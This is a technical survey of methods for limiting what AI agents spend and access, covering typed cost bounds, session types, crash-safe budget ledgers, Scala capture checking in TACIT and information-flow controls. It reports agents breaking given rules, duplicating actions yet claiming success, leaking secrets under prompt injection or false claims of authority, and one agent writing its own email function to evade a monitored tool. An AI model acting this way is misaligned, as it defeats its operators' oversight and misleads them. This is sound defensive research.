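A limit on the number of steps makes it possible to bound an agent's cost before it starts. *λ_A* (Liu, 2026) defines a small typed language for describing agents, with loops of the form fixₙ that repeat a step at most n times. Liu proves that the whole loop costs at most n × c if no call costs more than c. An agent limited to 20 steps, with calls at $0.01 each, therefore costs at most $0.20.

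That bound is too low for many agents. The theorem counts one call per step, but a typical step makes two, one to the model and one to a tool. In the tests, Liu counts both, which doubles the bound to $0.40 if each call costs $0.01. Liu's list of results checked in Coq includes the theorem that the loop stops, but not the cost theorem.

Counting two calls per step, the bound held in every test but was 2.5 to 3.3 times too high for agents that finished early:

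| Agent | Maximum steps | Maximum calls | Actual calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 20 | 40 | 15 |
| Self-learning | 10 | 20 | 8 |
| Refining a text | 5 | 10 | 3 |

For simple calculations that always run to the last step, the bound was exact.

The price c rises with each call, because Liu's agents add each result to the text they send with the next one. Suppose the first call costs $0.01 and each later one costs a cent more than the last. Twenty calls then cost $2.10. Multiplying the first price by 20 gives $0.20, which is far too low. Multiplying the last price by 20 gives a safe upper bound of $4.00, but this is nearly double the true cost. The polynomial potentials of amortized analysis could express the exact total, because that total grows in the same way as the number of comparisons between supplier quotes.

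Some agents have no step limit. Liu wrote a tool that looks for faults in agent configuration files and ran it on 835 files from GitHub. In 88 of them, it found no action or other means of ending the agent's loop. An agent like that could keep spending money for as long as the account allows.

### Fixing the order of actions

A budget limits how much an agent spends but doesn't ensure that it had permission to make a particular payment. A $60 refund uses the same amount of the budget whether or not a manager approved it. Concordat, Sikaroudi's Python library, addresses this problem with typed sessions, which adapt the session types that Nomos uses for auctions.

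In Sikaroudi's example, an agent has to verify a customer's identity, propose a refund and get a person's approval, in that order. The programmer states when each tool is available and what can follow it. Concordat checks these rules before any session begins, and rejects them if an agent could get stuck with no permitted way to finish. It also rejects a version of the agent with an added "instant refund" tool that skips the approval. During a session, Concordat shows the model only the tools that the rules allow at that point, and blocks any other call.

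Sikaroudi tested this on 50 simulated airline bookings in which the agent needed an explicit "yes" before changing anything. The simulated customers were impatient and at first replied with something like "just do it". The table compares Concordat with a standard agent that had the same rule in its instructions.

| Model | Agent | Runs with an unconfirmed change | Runs completed successfully |
|---|---|---|---|
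| GPT-4.1 | Standard | 13 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | Concordat | 0 of 50 | 22 of 50 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Standard | 29 of 128 | 112 of 128 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Concordat | 0 of 128 | 105 of 128 |

The differences in success could be due to chance. Concordat's zeros are guaranteed because the library and the scoring both looked for the same words, such as "yes" or "yeah". Both would accept "yes, but not that one" as permission. The more informative result is how often the standard agent broke a rule it had been given. In the first set of Haiku runs, 8 of the 13 tasks with an unconfirmed change still received full marks because the booking ended up as the customer wanted.

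Concordat also gives each agent a budget of tokens, tool calls and dollars. When an agent hands work to a helper, the helper's budget is deducted from its parent's. These checks all happen at run time. Sikaroudi suggests adding static budget types in future, so that a protocol could also limit an agent's spending in each phase of a session.

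## Keeping a budget intact across machines and failures

Rust's compiler can stop a program from spending a budget twice because it checks all the code that handles the budget. That protection ends when the program sends the budget to another machine, because the program has to turn the budget into a message and the compiler can't prevent a message from arriving twice. Suppose a coordinator sends a worker $100, receives no acknowledgement and sends the message again. If the worker's program creates a budget from each message, the worker has $200, and neither budget violates a typing rule.

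*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) presents a protocol for budgets shared among workers that may crash or lose contact. It begins with an overspend that can happen even when the budget is allocated correctly.

### Three payments from a grant of two

A coordinator has permission to make two payments. It lets workers A and B make one each, so the shares add up to the grant, as the allocation rule in Agent Contracts requires. The table shows the coordinator's ledger and the payments actually made.

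| Event | Available | Reserved | Spent | Real payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B each receive one payment | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B makes its payment | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A sends a payment request, but no reply arrives | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The controller times out, assumes A is dead and refunds its payment | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B spends the refund | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| A's original payment goes through after all | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

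The ledger adds up to two in every row, but the company has made three payments. The refund was a mistake, because the controller treated a missing reply as proof that A had paid nobody.

Zhu and Wang therefore require two properties:

- **Ledger conservation:** at every moment, available + in transit + reserved + uncertain + spent + forfeited = issued.
- **Effect conservation:** exactly one reservation covers each real payment, and no reservation covers two payments.

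The example has ledger conservation but not effect conservation, because the refund cancelled the reservation for A's payment. The opposite failure occurs if a fault copies one unit of budget and two workers each reserve a copy. Every payment then has its own reservation, but the ledger contains more than the coordinator issued.

If no payment can cost more than its reservation, the two properties together give the bound the company wants:

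actual cost of settled payments + maximum cost of unsettled payments ≤ issued.

### One payment from reservation to settlement

Suppose a worker has $100 and wants to order a chair that costs at most $60. The worker's ledger is a database that survives crashes, and every order passes through a gateway, a service that makes the payment and keeps a record of it. The language model can propose orders, but it can't change the ledger. The payment goes through four steps:

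1. **Reserve.** In a single transaction, the ledger moves $60 from available to reserved and records the order under a unique key.
2. **Authorize.** A second transaction moves the $60 from reserved to uncertain and stores a signed permit for this order.
3. **Send.** The worker sends the order and permit to the gateway, which accepts each key only once. If the same order arrives again, the gateway returns the result it already has.
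4. **Settle.** The gateway sends a signed receipt for the actual price, say $45. The ledger records $45 as spent and makes $15 available again. A second copy of the receipt changes nothing, and the ledger rejects a receipt with a different price.

If the worker crashes between steps 1 and 2, its records show that it never sent the order, so it can take the $60 back when it restarts. If it crashes after step 2, its records can't rule out that the order was sent, so the $60 stays uncertain even if the crash came just before the order left. This can tie up money for an order that nobody received. But if the worker sent the order before updating the ledger, a crash in between could leave a real payment that the ledger still counted as unsent.

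Money leaves the uncertain category only when a receipt settles the payment, the gateway proves that the payment did not and will not happen, or an administrator writes the money off as forfeited. Forfeited money never becomes available again, even if evidence turns up later.

To prove that a payment won't happen, the gateway must report that it has no record of the order and use a fence to block the order if it arrives late. Each budget carries a generation number, and the fence makes the gateway reject new orders from older generations. A fence doesn't cancel an order the gateway has already accepted, so the money for that order stays uncertain until a receipt arrives.

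### Why waiting longer does not justify a refund

When a controller receives no reply, the order may never have reached the gateway, or the payment may have gone through and the reply may be late. The controller cannot distinguish these cases, and a refund is safe only in the first. A longer timeout makes a wrong refund less likely, but rules it out only if there is a known limit on how late a request can take effect.

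Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested how language models handle this uncertainty. The agents used simulated services for tasks such as charging customers, publishing posts and sending email, and Li compared their actions with a record of what the services had done. When a request timed out, frontier models instructed to act exactly once usually checked whether it had worked before trying again. They duplicated the action in 0.5 percent of episodes when the service had completed it and only the reply was missing, but in 56 percent when the request was still on its way and the check therefore found nothing. Across all the models, the agent reported success in 90 percent of the episodes with a duplicate.

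Li also proved that no method based only on checking can prevent this without a limit on the delay. If the network lost the request, the agent must eventually retry or the task will never be finished. A slow request looks the same as a lost one until then, so the agent retries in that case too, and both requests take effect. If the agent knows the limit, it can wait until the limit has passed and then check.

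An idempotency key removes the need to wait. The key identifies a request so that the service acts on it at most once, however many times it arrives. In Li's tests, duplicates fell from 28 percent to 4 percent when every action accepted a key. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off their first attempt or changed it when they retried.

Zhu and Wang's gateway uses such keys, but keys alone would not have prevented the third payment in their example. B's second payment was a separate purchase with its own key, so a gateway that checked only keys would have correctly accepted both it and A's payment. Only the ledger could show that both payments drew on the same unit of budget.

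*Pollard*, a Python library (Syed and Silaghi, 2026), handles lost workers differently. It reserves the estimated cost of each call in a shared database, but the reservation is a lease that expires unless the worker keeps renewing it. If a worker crashes, others can use its reserved money once the lease expires. But a worker that has only lost contact with the database may still complete its call. The proof that spending stays within the limit therefore assumes that workers keep their leases until they record the cost, and that the estimates are exact. In the tests, none of the 122 groups of runs in which workers kept their leases exceeded an exact limit. This result excludes calls that finished after a lease expired, which Syed and Silaghi report separately, so it doesn't cover a case like A's late payment.

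### A worker with two parents

Agents often divide a task and then combine the results. Suppose two researcher agents pass their findings to one reviewer, and each reports a remaining budget of $100. If both are reporting the same $100, which the coordinator issued once, a reviewer that adds the two figures will count $200 when only $100 exists.

Balances alone can't reveal this, so Zhu and Wang treat a budget as a set of individually identified units. Two budgets can merge only if they have no units in common, and the merger uses up both originals in a single transaction. Here the two sets are identical, so the ledger refuses to merge them. (In practice it can store ranges, such as cents 1 to 10,000, instead of listing every unit.)

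The reviewer can still read both sets of findings, because depending on someone's work doesn't transfer any of their money. If the researchers have separate budgets to hand over, the reviewer can also keep those budgets apart and charge each purchase to one of them.

### Spending while disconnected

Suppose two workers, P and Q, both know that the company has one unassigned payment left, and then they lose contact. No protocol can let either of them use that payment without asking the other and still prevent overspending. Under such a protocol, each worker would have to approve a request that reached only that worker. If requests reach both, P has the same information as when it was the only one with a request, so it approves, and so does Q. The company then makes two payments when it had only one left.

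Zhu and Wang conclude that no protocol can enforce the limit and also let disconnected workers spend from a shared remainder. Letting the workers choose at random doesn't help, because both might still approve. But if the company assigns the payment to P in advance, P can use it while disconnected, and Q must refuse.

Database researchers have long used this method for stock and other quantities. O'Neil's *The Escrow Transactional Method* (1986) describes a way for a sales clerk to hold goods while a customer decides, without blocking all other orders. If a warehouse has 100 items and one customer is considering 50, the database sets those 50 aside and records that stock could fall as low as 50. A second order for 50 that must leave at least 20 in stock then fails, because stock could fall to zero, but a small enough order can go ahead.

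O'Neil applied the same reasoning to lost replies. If a company loses contact with a foreign site in the middle of a deal, the money stays in escrow until it is clear that the other party can't have completed it.

*Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants* (Balegas, Serra and colleagues, 2015) presents the bounded counter, which keeps a budget without a central record. If a counter stands at 40 and must not fall below 10, there are 30 units to spend, and three data centres can have 10 each. A data centre can spend its own units without contacting the others. It can also transfer units to another data centre, deducting them from its own share before the transfer reaches the recipient. Its record of what it has spent and given away is therefore always current, and out-of-date information about transfers it has received can only make its recorded share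 too low.

If the connection between data centres fails, each can keep spending its own units, but they can't transfer any. Balegas and colleagues tested counters that started at 6,000. Clients using ordinary replicated counters read and checked the value before subtracting, but they still overspent, and by more as the number of clients grew. Neither the bounded counter nor a central counter went below its limit, but clients in distant data centres waited much longer for each operation on the central one.

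*Just-Right Consistency* (2018) uses a health system's budget as an example. Any site can record income immediately, since income can't push the balance below zero. Each site can also buy supplies until its share of the budget runs out.

Fixed shares can leave one worker with no budget while another has plenty. Bounded counters reduce this problem by moving units between data centres in the background. A data centre that runs low requests half the difference between its share and that of a better-supplied one, which transfers at most half of what it has per request.

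A bounded counter only has to protect a number in a database, where subtracting a unit and using it are the same event. An agent's payment happens in someone else's system, so Zhu and Wang needed to add the uncertain category and the gateway.

### What the proofs and tests cover

Zhu and Wang prove by hand that ledger and effect conservation hold after every step of their protocol, including steps interrupted by a crash or a lost connection. They also prove that the ledger settles each payment at most once, and that money it has reclaimed from an old generation can't also pay for a late order.

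They checked small cases with TLC, a program that explores every state a system can reach. With two units of budget and two workers, none of the 16,592 distinct states broke the rules. When they added refunds after a timeout, TLC quickly found the failure. When they removed the checks that merged budgets are current and have no units in common from a separate model of merging, four units of budget turned into eight. These searches are exhaustive only for the sizes tested, so the guarantee for larger systems depends on the proofs.

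They also built a small prototype with two processes, one for the ledger and one for the gateway. Over ten scenarios, they killed a process nine times, just before or after it saved a change. A separate checker found no violations, and it detected the problem when they ran a version with the faulty refund. The prototype didn't include transfers between ledgers or merging, and the tests used no language model or real payment service. Both researchers work for Accentrust, a company that develops governance technology for AI agents. They haven't released the code, so outsiders can't yet repeat the tests.

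The guarantee on real spending depends on several assumptions about the systems around the ledger:

- A database transaction takes effect completely or not at all, and survives a crash once it is complete.
- The gateway accepts each key once, enforces fences, and gives truthful answers about what happened to an order.
- The gateway prevents a charge from exceeding the amount reserved.
- Agents have no way to make a payment except through the gateway.

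Many services would not meet the requirements for the gateway. Li modelled the simulated services on common industry practice. The billing service accepts a key for each charge, but the email, ticketing and software deployment services do not. If a service issues receipts but can't prove that it never acted on a request, money for a payment with no receipt may stay uncertain forever. The limit still holds, but a worker whose payments keep ending this way eventually has nothing left to spend. If the only evidence is the agent's own report, the ledger still adds up, but it no longer limits what the company actually pays.

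## Access: permissions tracked in types

Access accumulates as a growing set of permissions or a rising secrecy level, instead of as a sum. Reading a file doesn't use up the permission to read it, and limiting how often an agent reads it wouldn't help much, because the agent can leak a supplier's bid after reading it once. The agent also can't give back what it has learned, whereas a ledger can return unspent money to the agent's budget.

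A designer can slow the accumulation of permissions by making some of them single-use or temporary. A manager's approval for one refund could be an affine value, which the agent uses up when it pays the refund. Access to a folder could end when the task that needs it ends. Neither measure reverses what the agent has already done.

### Capabilities and capture checking

In Move, capabilities are values that authorize whoever holds them to create tokens. Capabilities can also grant access to a file, a network or an account. Programs can't forge them, so code without a capability for the bids file can't open that file. The idea dates from 1966, and most systems that use it check capabilities only while a program runs. The general-purpose language Scala 3 has an experimental feature, capture checking, that also tracks them in types.

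Suppose `bids` is a capability for reading the supplier bids and `mail` is one for sending email. A function that takes a supplier's name and looks up its bid has the type

`String ->{bids} Bid`.

The part in braces is the capture set, which lists every capability the function might use. A function that looks up the bid and emails it has the capture set {bids, mail}. A function with an empty capture set is pure, which means it can calculate a result but can't affect anything else.

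In *Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)*, Pham, Bračevac and colleagues (2026) describe a function that will run any task with the capture set {net}, where `net` is access to the network. If a program gives it a task that reads a secret file and sends the contents over the network, the compiler rejects the program because the task also needs file system access. Putting a capability inside another object doesn't hide it, since the object's type then lists the capability too.

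### Permissions that end with a block

TACIT, which Odersky and colleagues presented in March 2026, applies capture checking to the short Scala programs that their agents write. To read a file, a program has to request access to a folder:

```
requestFileSystem("/bids") { fs =>
  fs.access("chairs.txt").read()
}
```

The capability `fs` is valid only inside the braces. An agent might try to keep it by returning a function that reads the file later:

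```
val later = requestFileSystem("/bids") { fs =>
  () => fs.access("chairs.txt").read()
}
later()
```

The function this block returns has the capture set {fs}. But `fs` doesn't exist outside the block, so the type of the block's result can't mention it, and the compiler rejects the program. *Scoped Capabilities for Polymorphic Effects* (2022), an early account of capture checking, describes a similar check, whose error message includes the words "a capability persists longer than its allowed lifetime". *What's in the Box* (2025) proves, for a small model of the language, that programs can't use a capability of this kind outside its block. The proof checker Lean verified the proof.

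Some of TACIT's checks still happen at run time. The library rejects requests for files outside the folder and limits programs to listed network hosts and commands.

Blocks also keep a file accessible until they end, even if the program has finished with it. *Typestate via Revocable Capabilities* (2025) describes a Scala prototype in which a program can give up a capability earlier, and the type system tracks whether the capability is still valid.

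### Using secrets without reading them

Ending access to a folder doesn't erase what the agent has read there. The first program above returns the file's contents as ordinary text, which the agent can keep. For secret files, TACIT therefore prevents the agent from seeing the contents at all.

When a program reads a file that the user has marked as classified, it gets a value of type `Classified[String]`, a sealed wrapper around the text. The program can transform the text with `map`, which accepts only pure functions. It accepts a function that counts the words but rejects one that emails them, because that function's capture set would include `mail`. The result of `map` is also sealed. If the agent prints a sealed value, it sees only "Classified(****)", while the user's terminal shows the real text.

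Some tasks, such as summarizing a contract, need a language model to read the secret. TACIT sends these tasks to a separate model that the user trusts, typically one running on the user's own computer, and the answer comes back sealed.

These protections carry over from one turn of a conversation to the next. Odersky and colleagues give an example with two turns:

1. The user asks for a summary of a secret contract. The agent's program opens the folder, reads the contract as a sealed value, sends it to the trusted model and prints the sealed summary. The user sees the summary and the agent sees asterisks.
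2. The user then asks how long the summary is. The agent's program applies a pure function that measures its length, and prints the result. Again, only the user sees the number.

The agent's access to the folder ended with the first block, so the agent can't use the folder in the second turn. The summary is still available but remains sealed. The agent has gained no further access to the folder or knowledge of the contract.

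### What the TACIT experiments found

Odersky and colleagues tested two models on a software project with a folder of passwords, a database and confidential documents. In 120 trials per model, the user asked for something legitimate, but a file contained a prompt injection, text written to make an agent follow an attacker's instructions. In another 11, the user asked for secrets directly or falsely claimed authority to see them. The table shows how many trials ended without a leak.

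| Model | Type of trial | Sealed secrets | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Prompt injection | 120 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Malicious user | 11 of 11 | 9 of 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | All | 131 of 131 | 129 of 131 (98.5%) |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Prompt injection | 120 of 120 | 117 of 120 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Malicious user | 11 of 11 | 3 of 11 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | All | 131 of 131 | 120 of 131 (91.6%) |

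The totals understate how unsafe the unprotected agents were against malicious users, since MiniMax revealed secrets in 8 of those 11 trials. When secrets are sealed, the compiler rejects programs that would leak them, so safety doesn't depend on the model's judgement. The perfect scores are therefore evidence that TACIT was built correctly, not that these two models can be trusted.

The protection didn't stop the agents from doing legitimate work. In the prompt-injection trials, Claude completed 99.2 percent of the users' tasks with sealed secrets and 83.3 percent without. The researchers suspect that their set-up caused much of this difference, because the unprotected agent often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about an attack. MiniMax completed 90 percent with sealed secrets and 88.3 percent without.

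They also compared typed programs with ordinary tool calling, in which a model requests one action at a time. On simulated customer-service tasks, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher when writing Scala. At most 8 percent of these programs needed a second attempt to compile. On 300 real software issues, MiniMax solved 41.7 percent with Scala and 43.3 percent with its usual tools, a difference of about five issues.

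The results were more mixed on AgentDojo, a standard set of prompt-injection tests, where Odersky and colleagues compared TACIT with CaMeL, a defence that tracks secret and untrusted data while a program runs. Only one of 1,926 attacks on TACIT succeeded, and in that case the agent booked the right hotel but quoted a review containing the attacker's recommendation. But with the model o4-mini, TACIT completed 53 percent of office tasks and CaMeL 81 percent. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT completed 64 percent of travel tasks and CaMeL 1 percent.

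### What TACIT doesn't protect against

Odersky and colleagues exclude three problems from TACIT's guarantees:

- **Wrong answers.** An agent can use only the files it is allowed to and still recommend the wrong supplier.
- **Side channels.** The time that a pure function takes can reveal something about a secret, as in the timing attacks on private databases.
- **External commands.** If a program starts another program, such as a version-control tool, the Scala compiler can't check what that program does. The protection is then only as good as the list of permitted commands.

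The guarantees also depend on someone marking the right files as classified. An agent can read and repeat anything in an unmarked file that it has access to.

Some features of ordinary Scala, such as type casts, can prevent the compiler from tracking a capability. TACIT compiles agents' programs in "safe mode", which bans these features. Mazur's *Scala 3.8.3 is now available!* describes safe mode as an experimental part of that release. Programs in safe mode can call library code marked `@assumeSafe`, which programmers write outside safe mode and have to check themselves. As with `unsafe` code in Rust, a mistake in this library code can break the guarantee for every program that uses it.

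Users have to trust TACIT's reusable library, which is about 1,000 lines long, as well as the Scala compiler, the software that runs the compiled programs and the model that reads the secrets. Researchers have proved that capture checking is sound, but not yet that safe mode delivers everything TACIT relies on. *Making the AI agents safe with Scala* (Biały and Warchoł, 2026) announces a continuously running agent built on TACIT and mentions security exercises in which people used frontier AI to look for exploits against it.

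### Adding agents to a typed language

TACIT checks the programs that an agent writes, but the application around the agent can also contain mistakes. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) proposes writing the whole application in one typed language, with an ordinary function called `agent`. When a program calls this function, a model writes a new program of the type the caller expects. The computer checks the new program, which can also call `agent`, and then runs it.

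Their main theorem is that adding this function preserves the language's guarantees. If the types ensure that every program writes only to one folder, for example, then every program that calls agents also writes only to that folder. The proof has four steps:

1. Start with a well-typed program that calls agents.
2. Replace each agent call with an ordinary function in the same language, which asks the model for a program, type-checks the reply and runs it.
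3. If the reply contains more agent calls, replace them in the same way. This must end, because each call has a limit on how deeply agents can call other agents.
4. The new program makes the same tool calls as the original, but it is now an ordinary program in the language. The language's guarantee therefore applies to it, and so to the original.

Types can also limit what an agent does with information. In one example, an agent compiles bibliographies from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. The function that saves a citation accepts only values of type `Trusted Bib`, which the agent can get only by fetching them from DBLP. Over 100 tasks, none of the agent's 925 citations had a made-up author, year or identifier, while an ordinary agent with a web search tool got 19 of 1,002 wrong.

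An agent can give a helper stricter limits than its own, but not looser ones. If an agent's type allows access only to DBLP and the bibliography file, it can't start a helper that has general access to the computer.

The theorem preserves only the guarantees a language already has. If the language's types don't track money, they won't limit what agents spend. Zhou and colleagues suggest that linear types, graded types and amortized analysis could add single-use authorizations and resource bounds, but they haven't built this.

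### Recording the most sensitive data in a session

A type checker can't always determine the sensitivity of data before a program runs. A tool that queries the company database might return public prices or private salaries, depending on the query. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) therefore tracks sensitivity during each session.

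Their system, built at Microsoft, has four levels: Public, Internal, Confidential and Restricted. If a session is at level s and the agent reads data at level r, the session moves to

max(s, r).

The level never falls. The system also records whether the agent has read anything that must stay inside the company. If it has, and its next call would use a tool that sends data outside, the system blocks the call and ends the session. In one of their examples, an agent works through four steps:

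| Step | Level of the data | Session level afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read public documents | Public | Public | Allowed |
| Look up product prices | Public | Public | Allowed |
| Look up employees' salaries | Confidential, must stay inside | Confidential | Allowed |
| Upload a file to the cloud | None read | Confidential | Blocked, and the session ends |

Each tool is acceptable by itself. These run-time checks block the upload only because of what the agent read in the salary query, and would have allowed it before then.

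The system also checks an agent's tools before the session begins, and this check is much stricter. It rejects any agent that combines a tool that handles confidential data with one that sends data outside. Based on the published list of policies, it would have rejected the agent in the table at the start. It would also have rejected another of the researchers' examples, an agent that reads only public data and posts a harmless summary. In the default mode, the check rejects 79.2 percent of pairs of policies and 95.5 percent of groups of three. In a more permissive mode, it rejects 42.5 and 60.5 percent. These figures depend on the 16 policies the researchers chose. They demonstrated the run-time checks on three scenarios, so there is little evidence of how those checks would affect real work.

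Zhou and colleagues tested a similar approach, in which an agent that reads untrusted text has only as much authority afterwards as the source of that text. They simulated a worst case on AgentDojo's workplace-chat tasks by making any helper that read an injected instruction obey it. Each of four models attempted 735 runs. With the restrictions, no attack succeeded, but each model completed only 294 to 351 tasks. Without them, 114 to 310 attacks succeeded against each model, and each completed 494 to 558 tasks.

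More precise labels can avoid some unnecessary blocks. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes labels that list who may read each piece of data. Suppose an agent works for Alex, who has an email from Priya about sales figures and another from Marco, who isn't allowed to see them. The agent reads both emails, so anything it writes afterwards has the readers

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}.

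The agent can't send Marco a reply without asking Alex first. If Priya had copied Marco on the original email, his name would be in both sets, and the agent could reply without asking Alex. An experimental version of GitHub's Copilot command-line tool tracks labels for some data sources and shows the user a warning when an action would break a rule.

### Two safe agents that are unsafe together

A company can give each agent a harmless set of permissions and still be at risk if the agents work together. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves this with an example of only three capabilities.

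Suppose u₁ is the ability to add suppliers to the company's records, u₂ is the ability to approve payments, and f is the ability to pay a fake supplier. The company wants to prevent f. There is one rule for gaining new capabilities:

{u₁, u₂} → f.

This means that anyone who has both u₁ and u₂ also has f. The closure of a set, written cl, is everything its holder can eventually reach by applying such rules. For two agents, A and B, the closures are:

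1. A has u₁. The rule also requires u₂, so it doesn't apply, and cl({u₁}) = {u₁}.
2. B has u₂. The rule also requires u₁, so cl({u₂}) = {u₂}.
3. Together they have both, so the rule applies, and cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}.

Neither agent can reach f alone, but together they can. Checking each agent more carefully wouldn't reveal the problem, because both checks are already correct.

The problem can't arise if every rule has only one prerequisite. Then anything the two agents can reach together starts from a capability that one of them already has, so that agent could reach it alone.

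Spera acknowledges that the mathematics isn't new and that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. The paper's contribution is applying it to AI agents and working out how hard the resulting checks are. Spera also examined 900 recorded sequences of tool use and found that 42.6 percent included a step with several joint prerequisites. Most such steps are presumably harmless, like choosing the best travel package after finding both flights and hotels. The figure suggests that joint requirements are common but doesn't show how often they are dangerous.

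### The extra rule a type system needs

A type system that only compares each agent's capabilities with a list of forbidden ones would accept both A and B, so a type system must also check their combined capabilities. Spera does this with minimal unsafe sets, which are sets of capabilities that can reach something forbidden but would become safe if they lost any one member. In the example, these are {f} and {u₁, u₂}. A group of agents is unsafe exactly when its combined capabilities contain at least one of these sets.

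The same test could be a condition in a typing rule. If T[R] A is the type of a computation that uses the capabilities in R and returns an A, the rule for running one computation after another would be

sequence: from Γ ⊢ t : T[R] A and Γ, x : A ⊢ u : T[S] B, infer Γ ⊢ let x = t in u : T[R ∪ S] B, provided that R ∪ S contains no minimal unsafe set.

The final condition makes the compiler reject a program that uses both u₁ and u₂. Without it, the rule would record both uses but still accept the program.

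The check has to use the whole union of capabilities, because testing only pairs would miss forbidden combinations of three or more. Microsoft's policy, for example, prevents an agent from posting publicly if it has read both private data and untrusted text. Any two of these capabilities are allowed together, but all three would let an attacker leak private data through instructions in the untrusted text.

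Capture checking doesn't yet have a rule like this. The extension by Pham and colleagues lets a function accept any capability except those of a certain kind, such as access to the network. That bans the whole kind from the code it applies to, whereas a joint rule would let code use the network if it can't read private data.

To test whether a particular union is safe, a checker can compute its closure and see whether it contains anything forbidden, which takes time proportional to the size of the list of rules. The checker doesn't need to find all the minimal unsafe sets, which may take an impractically long time for a large system. *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026) expresses the closure calculation in Datalog, an established language for deriving facts from rules.

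Listing the joint rules is harder, since the check can't detect a dangerous combination that nobody has written down. The checker also needs information about all the agents that might work together. If one program starts both A and B, its type can include the capabilities of both. If two departments start them separately, neither program's type includes both sets of capabilities, so the company needs a shared record. Policies that compare several runs are even harder to enforce.

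That record is needed even when permissions are temporary. Suppose agent A adds a fake supplier on Monday and then loses its permission to add suppliers. On Tuesday, agent B gains permission to approve payments. The two permissions never existed at the same time, but B can pay the fake supplier because it is still in the records. The union therefore has to include the capabilities agents have used in the past as well as those they hold now.

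## Can typed budgets bound what an AI system accumulates?

Money and permissions add up differently, but the case for a limit on either has the same structure. It rests on five premises:

1. Every relevant action passes through the checked interface.
2. The interface has an upper bound on each action's cost before the action runs.
3. Only an authority outside the system can create or refill the budget.
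4. The total is at most the sum of the costs of the separate actions.
5. The total that the budget limits is the one people care about.

The argument extends the inequality behind Khan's cap on calls to language models. For an initial budget B, real costs cᵢ, and bounds rᵢ that the interface deducts in advance,

total ≤ c₁ + … + cₙ ≤ r₁ + … + rₙ ≤ B.

Premise 4 gives the first inequality and premise 2 the second. The third follows from premise 3, because the interface rejects any action the budget can't cover. Premise 1 ensures that the list of n actions is complete. The system's total accumulation therefore stays within its initial budget, and premise 5 explains why we want this bound. As with a privacy budget, the bound holds even if the system chooses each action after seeing the result of the last.

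The argument does not rely on types, so a plain run-time meter supports the same conclusion if the premises hold. Types help only where they make a premise easier to establish, for example by rejecting a program that copies its budget or has another way to access the money.

### A small version of the gatekeeper proposal

The argument is a special case of a more ambitious idea. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed that developers of dangerous AI systems should have to provide a quantitative safety guarantee, built from three components:

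- A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects the outside world.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

The guarantee can cover the AI's outputs instead of the AI itself. The verifier checks each output before anyone uses it, so the AI can remain a black box.

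For the purchasing agent, the specification is "spend at most $500". The world model is the price list and the assumption that every payment goes through the interface. The verifier is the type checker, with a meter for anything the checker can't settle in advance. This specification is easy. Hand-written rules for limited properties are at level 3 on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale, which runs from 0 (no specification) to 7 (everything humans might want).

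The world model is harder to get right, and its errors accumulate too. If the model's probability of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a policy that is provably safe for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an ε of one in 10,000, the guaranteed probability of safety falls to 22 percent over 15,000 steps, about the number of calls made by the agent that ran up a $50,000 bill. A price list that is nearly always right is therefore not enough for a long run, which needs prices that the supplier has fixed.

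### Actions that bypass the interface

An agent that can write code may not need the tools it has been given. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) describes one that writes its own email-sending function and so avoids the tool its company monitors. Listing approved tools doesn't solve this if the list includes an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) points out that the agent can then pass a forbidden program to the interpreter as data, and every request it makes is still for an approved tool.

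Types have an advantage over a meter, which counts only the actions that reach it, because a compiler such as TACIT's checks the agent's whole program. But neither the compiler nor the meter controls what happens on someone else's computer. Suppose the purchasing agent spends $20 to open a cloud account and starts a second agent there. If the second agent can spend only what the first passes to it, the $500 limit covers both. If the cloud provider instead bills the company at the end of the month, the second agent could run up $5,000 while the interface shows $20.

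Debts are harder to catch because the agent can incur them without making a payment. It could email a supplier and agree to buy $5,000 worth of chairs next month. The interface would record one email that cost nothing. If the company has to honour the agreement, it is already far over budget.

The remedy in both cases is to put the check where the obligation arises. The company can use prepaid cloud accounts and tell suppliers that an order is valid only with a permit from the payment gateway. These are arrangements with banks, providers and suppliers, so no compiler can prove they are in place.

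### Costs that arrive later

Some actions have no obvious maximum cost. A subscription at $20 a month costs $20 today but may continue for years, and a server at $3 an hour keeps adding charges until somebody turns it off.

A meter that deducts each charge only when it falls due can mislead the agent. After the first $20 monthly subscription charge, it shows $480, enough for eight purchases at $60. If the agent makes all eight, it can't pay for the second month. The meter can block the second payment, but that doesn't cancel the contract. If the contract lasts a year, the interface should reserve $240 at the start, which leaves the agent $260, enough for four purchases.

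The interface can therefore require a time limit on every continuing cost. A server that shuts itself down after 24 hours costs at most $72. A type can enforce the limit by making the price depend on the duration, so a program that starts a server without stating a duration doesn't compile. Like the estimates for calls to language models, this bound is only as reliable as the information it is based on, which here is the contract terms and the shutdown mechanism.

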